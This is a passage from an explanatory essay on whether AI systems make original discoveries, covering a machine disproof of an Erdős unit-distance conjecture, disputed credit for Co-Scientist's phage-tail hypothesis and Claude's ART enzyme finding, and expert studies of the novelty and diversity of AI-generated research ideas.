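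2. Every prime that splits in this way offers a choice of which factor to put on top, so s primes give about 2^s numbers of length 1. But the denominators multiply too (5 × 13 × 17 and so on), and larger denominators require a finer grid with more points. This is why Erdős's count grows so slowly.
3. The new construction keeps the denominator fixed and enlarges the number system instead. A number field consists of the fractions together with the solutions of some equation, and its degree measures how large it is. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, which gives f separate choices. Not every combination of factors corresponds to an actual number, but a counting argument shows that enough of them do.
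4. The field's equivalent of whole numbers, divided by the fixed denominator, forms a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions, or f complex coordinates. We take all the lattice points in a bounded region and keep one complex coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. The field is of a type in which a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore gives another lattice point nearby, exactly one unit away in the plane.
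5. As f grows, the number of points and the average number of unit neighbours both grow exponentially. If there were 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each, for example, every point would have about n^0.1 neighbours, because 2 is about 1,000^0.1. That would make roughly n^1.1 pairs.

The construction fails if the lattice becomes too sparse as the degree rises. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found infinite towers of number fields that avoid this problem.

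The model's proof used many primes, each of them once. After reading it, Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough if he allowed high powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues describe the original argument as "unnecessarily subtle", though it was correct.

### Why nobody had tried it

Mathematicians already had the separate pieces. Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the construction. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used splitting primes in a similar way, and others had used lattices from infinite towers in coding theory and sphere packing. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs.

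According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea is to let the degree of the field go to infinity. Sawin explains why this was hard to see. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its points. Whichever field you choose, the growth rate is the same as for Erdős's grid, so you would have no reason to expect a sequence of larger fields to help.

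Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians, had looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited degree and made no progress. He had considered raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. His attempt is good evidence that the step wasn't obvious even to an expert looking in roughly the right place.

Most people weren't looking where the model found its proof. Thomas Bloom says that to find it, a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number fields and know the relevant theory of towers. In his view the model met all four requirements, and its persistence mattered as much as its range of knowledge.

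According to ScienceAlert, OpenAI published the prompt and an account of the model's reasoning. Timothy Gowers writes that nobody intervened once the model had the problem, and Alon and colleagues say it generated the mathematics in one go. People then used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to improve the presentation. Arul Shankar found that the model spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It tried many ideas quickly until it wrote that "Number fields deserve a closer look", and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. If the account is faithful, the model chose both the direction and the main tool. Gowers warns that much more may be going on behind each published step.

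### What the mathematicians thought of it

OpenAI asked these mathematicians to comment, so they aren't a random sample of the profession. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through.

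Others had reservations. Bloom was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less so when he saw that it was a natural generalisation of Erdős's grid. He thinks some specialists will be disappointed because the result offers no new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample with similar effort if someone had assembled them to look for one, though she adds that nobody had any particular reason to do so.

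Wood also criticises the model's paper for leaving out closely related work. Readers assume that a human mathematician who doesn't cite a paper hadn't seen it, but they can't assume this of a model trained on much of the literature. Victor Wang thinks the reasoning suggests that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The source claim fits this proof well because the model relied heavily on what mathematicians had written.

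### Could a public model have done the same?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, raised a different objection in *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective in 2026. The mathematician Xiao Ma had used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Hoel argues that OpenAI's announcement lacked a control. Without knowing what older models could do, nobody can tell whether the new one was much better or whether OpenAI had searched many problems until it found one unusually easy for a machine.

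The reproduction did involve hints, however. Hoel read the transcript and says Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel considers this help minimal and thinks a program could provide it automatically.

To judge how much such help is worth, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to state, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but it is worth more here because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Ma's model was given this hint. Whoever picked the idea to expand may also have known which one led to the answer.

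Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, responded to the reproduction by saying that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Going by the evidence Hoel describes, the internal model needed less help, but we can't say how much less. A fair test would give both models the original prompt many times and count the successes.

If GPT-5.5 Pro could nearly do the same, the disproof is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability between models. Hoel is probably also right that the choice of problem mattered, since models have failed on most problems in the sweeps that reported failures.

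It matters much less for originality. The disproof was new when the internal model produced it, even though another model can find it with hints. If anything, a successful reproduction suggests that the ability isn't limited to one secret system. Search doesn't rule out originality either, because people also try many ideas and publish the one that works. The primitive-set proof is less open to Hoel's objection because it came from a public model and Arb Research's reruns give a rough success rate.

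### Known tools in new combinations

The table sorts the main ingredients of the two proofs.

| Problem | Already known | New |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive sets | A divisibility chain meets a primitive set at most once; random chains in combinatorics; the von Mangoldt function | Using a random chain with von Mangoldt weights to limit the scores of primitive sets |
| Unit distances | Erdős's grid as a set of complex numbers; numbers built from splitting primes; infinite towers of number fields | Letting the degree of the field grow without limit to place points in the plane |

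Both proofs gave new results. The primitive-set problem is the less famous of the two, but its proof also has a good claim to be a new method, because people soon used it to settle other conjectures. The unit-distance proof has a weaker claim so far. Sawin tried to extend its construction to two related questions, one about how few different distances a set of points can have and one about unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to both.

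Neither model introduced a new framework. The closest candidate is what Tao calls the "developmental anatomy of integers", which treats a number as something that gains or loses prime factors over time. It grew out of the machine proofs, but people recognised the common idea and named it.

Both models combined known tools, but a test of originality that excluded their proofs for that reason would also exclude some of the most admired short proofs by people. Litt compares the disproof with Zeev Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a question about how to measure the complexity of simple functions. Dvir used elementary facts about polynomials, and Huang used a nineteenth-century theorem about matrices. Mathematicians admire both proofs because nobody else had seen that such familiar tools would work there. Erdős's own grid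 construction would be excluded too, since it applies classical results about sums of two squares to a problem in geometry.

The objection is stronger if originality requires a new tool. Litt thinks that well-known problems rarely have short, clever solutions, and that most of those in his own field need new theory. When Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved Erdős's question about the number of different distances, they brought unexpected tools into the subject that then helped solve many other problems. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed a much longer series of hints to find their proof than to find the machine's counterexample.

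By that standard, the disproof falls short of the best human work on a closely related problem. But the standard is a matter of degree, and most mathematics published by people would fall short too. Gowers doesn't expect the gap to last. He predicts that AI systems will soon solve many problems that can't easily be dismissed as easier than expected.

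## Two disputed discoveries in biology

A biologist may work on a result for years before publishing it. Until then, it exists only in notebooks, thesis drafts and emails, so searching the literature for an idea's origin won't find it. In 2025 and 2026, two AI systems proposed ideas that researchers say they already had but hadn't published. Google's Co-Scientist reached the same conclusion as a group at Imperial College London, whose leader was impressed. Anthropic's Claude found a family of virus genes that a researcher in Copenhagen says he had studied for four years, partly with Claude's help, and he suspects that the discovery wasn't Claude's own.

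### How DNA crosses between species

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA into it. Each type of tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages infect a single species or a few close relatives.

Some stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes travel between cells using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. When a phage infects the cell, the stretch copies itself and gets into virus particles, which carry it to another cell. It can bring along genes that make bacteria more dangerous. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial study a family of these elements called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). They showed in a 2023 paper that cf-PICIs build their own heads but take their tails from phages. It remained unclear how the same cf-PICIs had reached different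 species of bacteria, since a phage that infects one species usually can't infect the others.

Before trying Co-Scientist, the group had found the answer by experiment but had not yet published it. Cells release cf-PICI heads that contain DNA but have no tails. Outside the cell, these heads can attach to tails from phages that infect other species. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so one element can reach several species by using different tails.

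### What Co-Scientist did

Google presented Co-Scientist in February 2025. It consists of several agents, each the Gemini 2.0 language model with instructions for a particular job. One searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third combines or improves the best ones. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament in which the model compares two at a time, often by simulating a debate between scientists. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200, and the ratings change as they do in chess, so beating a highly rated rival adds more points than beating a low-rated one.

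In this tournament, the same language model writes the hypotheses and judges them, so the tournament lacks the independent check that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaEvolve had. A high rating reflects the model's own assessment, and a plausible mistake could also receive one. Penadés's unpublished experiments provided the outside check.

His group gave the system a page of background, the question of why cf-PICIs occur in so many species, and two published papers, including the group's own from 2023. The system's highest-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICI heads interact with tails from a wide range of phages, was the core of what the group had found.

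The Turkish newspaper Sözcü summarized a BBC report in *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, which says the system took two days to reach a result that had taken the group ten years. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not. The article also describes the "superbugs" as forming tails, which confuses the bacteria with the DNA elements inside them.

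The comparison between ten years and two days overstates the system's advantage. The group spent part of the ten years establishing the facts behind the puzzle and testing the answer in the laboratory. Co-Scientist started from published results of that work and did no testing.

### How much the earlier papers gave away

In March 2025 New Scientist pointed out that the 2023 paper had already described cf-PICIs as stealing phage tails to spread. To reach the unpublished finding, the system only had to propose that the tails could come from phages of other species. The question also concerned elements whose best-known peculiarity was building heads and borrowing tails, so tails were an obvious place to look. Timothy Gowers has proposed judging mathematical proofs by the length of the hints an expert would need. By that measure, the group had given Co-Scientist quite a lot of help.

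Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system put them together. He therefore accepts the source claim for this case, but argues that putting the pieces together was the hard part.

The last step was apparently not obvious to the people who knew the subject best. According to New Scientist, the researchers had assumed in 2023 that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and only later discovered that the elements could pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have got the right answer simply because it overlooked this assumption. If so, it was lucky, since a system that ignores what experts believe will usually do worse. But such a system may still help experts when they share a wrong assumption.

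An unpublished experiment makes a good test because the system can't have taken the answer from a journal. But a single test can't show how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is right. That would take many such questions, including those on which the system failed. The group also had the idea first, so it was at most new to the system.

Another of Co-Scientist's suggestions could turn out to be more original. Sözcü reports that Penadés said his group had never considered the idea and had started working on it. If experiments confirm it, the finding will rest on an idea that didn't come from the group, although it might still be in somebody else's paper.

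### Claude's search for unusual enzymes

Penadés knew what he had told the system and when. In the Claude case, nobody has published a complete record of that.

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and set up a laboratory in the San Francisco area. On 23 September it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, whereas cells normally copy DNA into RNA. Biologists use these enzymes to make DNA from RNA, and some gene-editing methods depend on them.

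*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why the company gave this job to a language model. Researchers usually search large DNA databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance. These programs miss anything odd that their programmers didn't think to include. A human expert might notice it, but can't read billions of sequences.

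The database held about 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Roughly 950 agents searched it for 21 hours, processing about 210 million tokens. They found more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems, and selected 20 for detailed study. Anthropic says this work would take an expert weeks or months.

According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report, Anthropic's scientists asked for new reverse transcriptase systems and suggested looking for undescribed partner genes beside the enzyme, but didn't mention repeated DNA. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and called the region "spectacular" because it saw an array of repeats,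 possibly like CRISPR. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report for the scientists.

The comparison with CRISPR explains the excitement. In CRISPR, a bacterium stores short pieces of DNA from past invaders between copies of a repeated sequence. It copies the stored pieces into short RNAs, which guide a protein to cut matching DNA. CRISPR is useful for editing genes because scientists can supply their own guide RNA. Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unexplained repeat in bacterial DNA.

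### What the experiments found

Anthropic named its system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which have unusually long DNA. It contains a reverse transcriptase gene, a partner gene of unknown function and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. The resemblance to CRISPR is limited. The gaps between ART's repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and it lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins.

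There is reasonable evidence that the array does something. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how Anthropic examined data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers measured the RNA made while a phage called SA1 infected bacteria. Many short RNAs came from the repeated region. Fifteen minutes after infection, they made up as much as 8 per cent of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA, according to SMARTmania. Anthropic's scientists then put the array into *E. coli*, which also produced short RNAs from it.

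Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the phage. The company's head, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" at the UN Security Council but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. That suggestion goes far beyond the experiments. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who read the report before its release, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic published.

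The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's claim that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the extra protein. Part of the array's location had also been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the enzyme in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, together with a non-coding region next to it. An agent reading that paper would have had good reason to look at the neighbouring DNA.

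### The Copenhagen researcher's account

Four days after the announcement, The New York Times reported on a claim by Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen who had recently finished his doctorate. He said the finding matched his team's work, which the team had been sharing with Claude. The Irish Times ran the same story as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

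The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* gives most of the dates in his account. The table combines these dates with the published record and Anthropic's account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The *Journal of Virology* paper describes the enzyme and the non-coding region beside it |
| 2022 | Mestre first finds the enzymes, by his account; other researchers publish the SA1 infection data |
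| From about 2023 | Mestre works regularly with Claude, to which he uploads drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes |
| By September 2025 | Mestre's group has identified the RNAs, by his account |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic forms its biology group |
| 23 September 2026 | Anthropic announces ART |
| 27 September 2026 | The New York Times reports Mestre's claims |
| 28 October 2026 | Anthropic last modifies its announcement |

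The sources disagree about when the RNA work was done. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* says Mestre's team had identified and characterised both the sequences and their RNAs in 2022, so the RNA work may be three years older than the date in the table. Mestre called the systems "jumbotrons" but had not published the results in a journal or as a preprint.

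Mestre also disputes Anthropic's description of the biology. He says that ART is nothing like CRISPR and is instead a retron system, in which a reverse transcriptase makes DNA from an RNA template encoded next to it. He thinks the architecture lets a jumbo phage produce large amounts of DNA and might allow several genetic edits at once.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre says he hadn't published, so the lack of an earlier publication doesn't contradict him. The October version of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), still calls the system novel and says that Claude found it with only high-level direction.

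### Three ways it could have happened

Claude may have learned about the systems from Mestre's drafts. He says it had access to his thesis, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also says his group had analysed the same 2022 infection data that Anthropic used. That overlap isn't strong evidence that Claude drew on his work, because anyone who wanted to know whether the array is active would look for existing measurements of RNA from an infected cell. The model could also have got this information without the drafts, contrary to what elDiarioAR suggests, because the phage DNA was in a database and the repeats are visible to anyone who examines the right stretch.

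There is some evidence against copying. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude identifying the family by reading its DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, the model could have noticed these without Mestre's thesis. But the signals don't explain why the supervising agent chose that stretch of DNA, the step where a hint from the training data would have mattered most. Claude's report also compared the array to CRISPR, a comparison Mestre rejects. A model repeating his thesis would more likely have called the systems retrons, though Claude could have picked up a vague idea of where to look from the thesis without picking up the rest.

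Mestre thinks it more plausible that people supplied the missing knowledge. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says there was probably more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In elDiarioAR, he raises the possibility that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered Claude towards them with prepared data. He told CNN he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and nothing he or anyone else has published shows deliberate steering.

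The milder version has some merit. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that the report's lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such experts know which enzyme family is worth searching and that useful partners often lie nearby, and the instructions included both facts. But experts can choose where to search without knowing what they will find.

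Finally, Claude and Mestre may have found the same thing separately. Finkelstein told CNN that it isn't unusual for research groups to reach the same result, and Amodei said a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system. The published evidence fits this explanation at least as well as the others. If this explanation is right, Mestre made the finding first, but it was still new to Claude and absent from the literature.

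If Claude took the finding from his drafts, it repackaged human knowledge, since unpublished drafts are also recorded knowledge. If people steered the search towards a known answer, the case is little evidence of what Claude can discover by itself. If Claude made the discovery independently, a model trained largely on existing text found a pattern in nature that nobody had described in print. Even then, it probably recognised the pattern's importance because it had learned about CRISPR from people. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, considers it "a real shift" for a system to judge what is interesting after receiving only a broad direction, but adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

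### Who contributed what

"Who discovered it?" has no single answer in either case, because different people and systems did different parts of the work.

| Contribution | Co-Scientist and phage tails | Claude and ART |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Penadés's group | Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family; by their account, Claude's agents chose the leads |
| Supplying unpublished data | Nobody, by Penadés's account; the group supplied published papers | Mestre uploaded drafts to Claude; Anthropic denies that they influenced the model through training |
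| Proposing the hypothesis | Penadés's group first, then Co-Scientist | Mestre first, by his account; Claude proposed it to Anthropic's scientists |
| Confirming it by experiment | Penadés's group, before it asked Co-Scientist | Anthropic's scientists showed that the array produces RNA; the system's function remains unknown |

People did all the laboratory work. Co-Scientist's contribution is fairly clear and modest, because the group had set the question, supplied the key paper and tested the answer. Claude had more freedom, since it received a whole database and had to find something worth asking about. If Anthropic's account is accurate, its agents did part of the work of finding a problem, which Adamczewski and Bloom considered the harder job in much of mathematics. Mestre's claim affects whether Claude was first, but it affects whether Claude did this unaided only if his drafts or someone's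 guidance played a part.

### Records that could settle the credit

Google could test Co-Scientist by repeating the run without the 2023 paper and blocking the system from finding it. If the same hypothesis still ranked first, the system would deserve more credit than the critics give it. The test would be invalid if the model had learned the paper's contents in training or had since been exposed to the group's published answer.

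Anthropic could address the suspicion that the agents were steered by releasing their complete instructions and every file they received, with dates. The logs should include the papers the agents opened and the message in which the supervising agent sent another to examine that stretch of DNA. Logs from the other sessions would also help, because a reader who sees one success can't tell whether the agents called dozens of other regions "spectacular" that turned out to be ordinary, or what happened to the rest of the 20 candidates.

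The logs would not show what the model had learned before the search began, but an independent auditor could search Mythos 5's training data for "jumbotrons", Mestre's name for the systems, and for distinctive sentences from his drafts. His account settings also matter, because since 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on the conversations of users who permit this. A thorough search that found nothing would make Mestre's concern about training much less likely to be correct, though finding the drafts would not prove that Claude used them.

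Researchers could also place artificial arrays of repeats beside enzyme genes in made-up phage DNA and count how often the agents notice them. No draft could have mentioned those arrays, so if the agents found most of them, the explanation that Claude spotted ART by reading the DNA would be much stronger. Researchers could also repeat the original search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything. However, he had been using Claude for about three years, and a model that old might fail simply because it was weaker.

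Mestre has some of the evidence. The 2021 paper had already described the enzyme, and dated drafts would show whether his group had also recognised the array and the partner gene. His chat history would show which of the three he had told Claude about, and when.

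## Research ideas judged blind by experts

Somebody thought each of the proofs and discoveries described so far was worth announcing, so we can learn little from them about what AI systems usually propose. To find out, researchers have collected large batches of ideas from language models and had experts rate them. In the most careful studies, the experts didn't know which ideas came from people.

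### Novel on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, for example to make it less biased or better at mathematics, because researchers can test such ideas cheaply within a few months.

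The competing ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament, much as Co-Scientist did. A language model rewrote all the proposals, human and machine, in the same style so that reviewers couldn't judge by the writing. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

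The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.84, on a scale starting at 1. The difference was statistically significant in three tests, but it was less than half the standard deviation of the scores, so the two groups overlapped considerably. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

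The human writers probably didn't submit their best work. Only 12 of them had their idea before the study, and on average the writers ranked their submitted ideas in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time on whether an idea was among the best or the worst, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A high novelty score means that reviewers who spent about half an hour on a proposal found it unfamiliar, which is much weaker than showing that nobody had thought of it before.

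### After a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each received a random idea on a topic they knew, without learning whether a person or the model had proposed it. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours' work, they each submitted their code and a short paper. Another 58 people reviewed the projects, 24 based on AI ideas and 19 on human ideas, without knowing which were which.

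| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up with higher scores on each measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

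Part of the drop came from changes to the experiments. Six AI proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. But leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

The information available to reviewers mattered more. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects knew whether the experiments had shown such improvements. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

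The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness under the same scrutiny. The people who wrote them may have known from experience which attractive ideas tend to fail. The agent had also chosen its proposals from a large pool by how good they looked on paper, which could favour ideas that look better than they are. Experiments are the natural way to check ideas in this field, and the agent had ranked its ideas without running any.

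### Old methods under new names

The reviewers in these studies judged merit and weren't specifically looking for copies. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that a document was plagiarised and look for its source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals written with the 2024 agent's code, four examples published by Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the idea to the finished paper.

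The experts judged that 36 per cent of the 50 documents either matched one or two earlier papers step by step or took much of their method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to those papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap for 24 per cent of all the documents. They couldn't reach some of the other authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

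One of the confirmed cases was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example from the 2024 study. It is a method for estimating how unsure a language model is, and each of its components corresponds to part of a 2023 paper. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, is renamed a "resonance graph".

Automatic detectors were poor at finding such sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A copy of one paper should be easier to detect than a mixture of several. When shown each proposal beside its original, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89 per cent of the copies. When they had to find the original with an academic search engine, the figures fell to 51 and 69 per cent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers, caught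 none of the 36 copies tried on them. The agent from 2024 also used an academic search engine to check its proposals, and discarded only about 1 per cent of them.

The 24 per cent is hard to interpret because nobody gave the experts human proposals with the same instructions, and people told to presume plagiarism will probably find more of it. In four cases, the supposed source's own authors lowered the experts' score by at least two points on a five-point scale. A close match also doesn't prove copying, as in the dispute between Anthropic and Mestre. But whether or not the confirmed proposals were copied, they were not historically new, so the common claim that AI only repackages recorded knowledge is at least partly right about them.

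### One unfamiliar idea, many times over

Suppose 300 researchers each ask a model for an idea and all receive the same one, which none of them has seen before. Each might reasonably rate it as novel, but together they have only one idea to work on. Studies that score proposals one at a time can't detect this problem, because they measure how novel each idea is, not how much the ideas differ from one another.

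The 2024 agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Si and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. The share of new ideas fell as the agent produced more, even though its prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them.

Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of AI proposals with those of human papers on the same topics. By one measure, the AI titles were 24 per cent less varied on average. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared in a title could tell AI and human titles apart 94 per cent of the time.

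More recent work compares whole collections of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the distribution of model ideas with the ideas in human papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents the literature up to a cutoff date and compares their proposals with what researchers published afterwards. *IdeaTaste* also cites findings that different models tend to produce similar ideas, so using several models may not restore much variety.

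### What 6,749 scientists thought

The largest study covers fields well beyond computer science. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review). About 68 per cent were in biology, 20 per cent in medicine, 9 per cent in the social sciences and 3 per cent in chemistry.

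For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers had 26 language models propose hypotheses from that material alone, and sent five of the proposals to the paper's authors. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Few people could know the puzzles better than these scientists, but they rated only AI ideas, so this was not a blind comparison with human ones.

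The 19 models that answered without extended reasoning proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper. The reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range of ideas, a difference that their size alone didn't explain. It remained unclear whether they covered as wide a range as people. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, so newer systems may behave differently.

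Even the reasoning models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship, for example that a supplement doesn't improve sleep. People don't propose them often either, but every model proposed them less often than people did, including two research agents, at least one of which could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that models have few examples to learn from because journals prefer positive findings. Failed experiments stay in notebooks, and researchers tell each other in person what isn't worth trying.

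If so, a gap in recorded human knowledge has caused a gap in what the models suggest. But the result concerns what they propose when asked for hypotheses in general. A model can easily add "not" to a claim on request, but knowing which missing effect would surprise the specialists in a field is harder.

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. When measured similarity rose by 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the closest match, the probability rating rose by about a third of a point and the novelty rating fell by about as much. An extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt an idea about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty. Similarity to their own ideas also raised their willingness, even after the researchers allowed for the other ratings.

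Some of this preference may be vanity, but an author whose hypothesis has survived testing also has a good reason to believe similar ones. Whatever its cause, the preference is a problem for AI developers. If they reward a model for ideas that experts would adopt, they may train it to propose what those experts already think, which is the "echo chamber" that Silver and Sutton warned about.

Existing language models were poor substitutes for the scientists. Bao and colleagues tested three as judges, and none gave ratings that had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Shown two biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated as more novel 69 per cent of the time. For comparison, reviewers who read the same conference papers agree on which of two is better about 61 per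 cent of the time. So at least some of the scientific judgement that Shalyt and colleagues found missing from published text can be recorded and learned, though a model trained this way learns experts' current taste.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

If many scientists rely on similar tools, each may benefit while their field studies a narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for this pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent.

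Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on related subjects lie close together, then measured how far batches of papers spread. The typical spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI, and there was some narrowing in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

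These are correlations, because nobody assigned AI tools to scientists at random. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted the tools sooner. Hao and colleagues still found the advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but publication records don't capture every difference between them.

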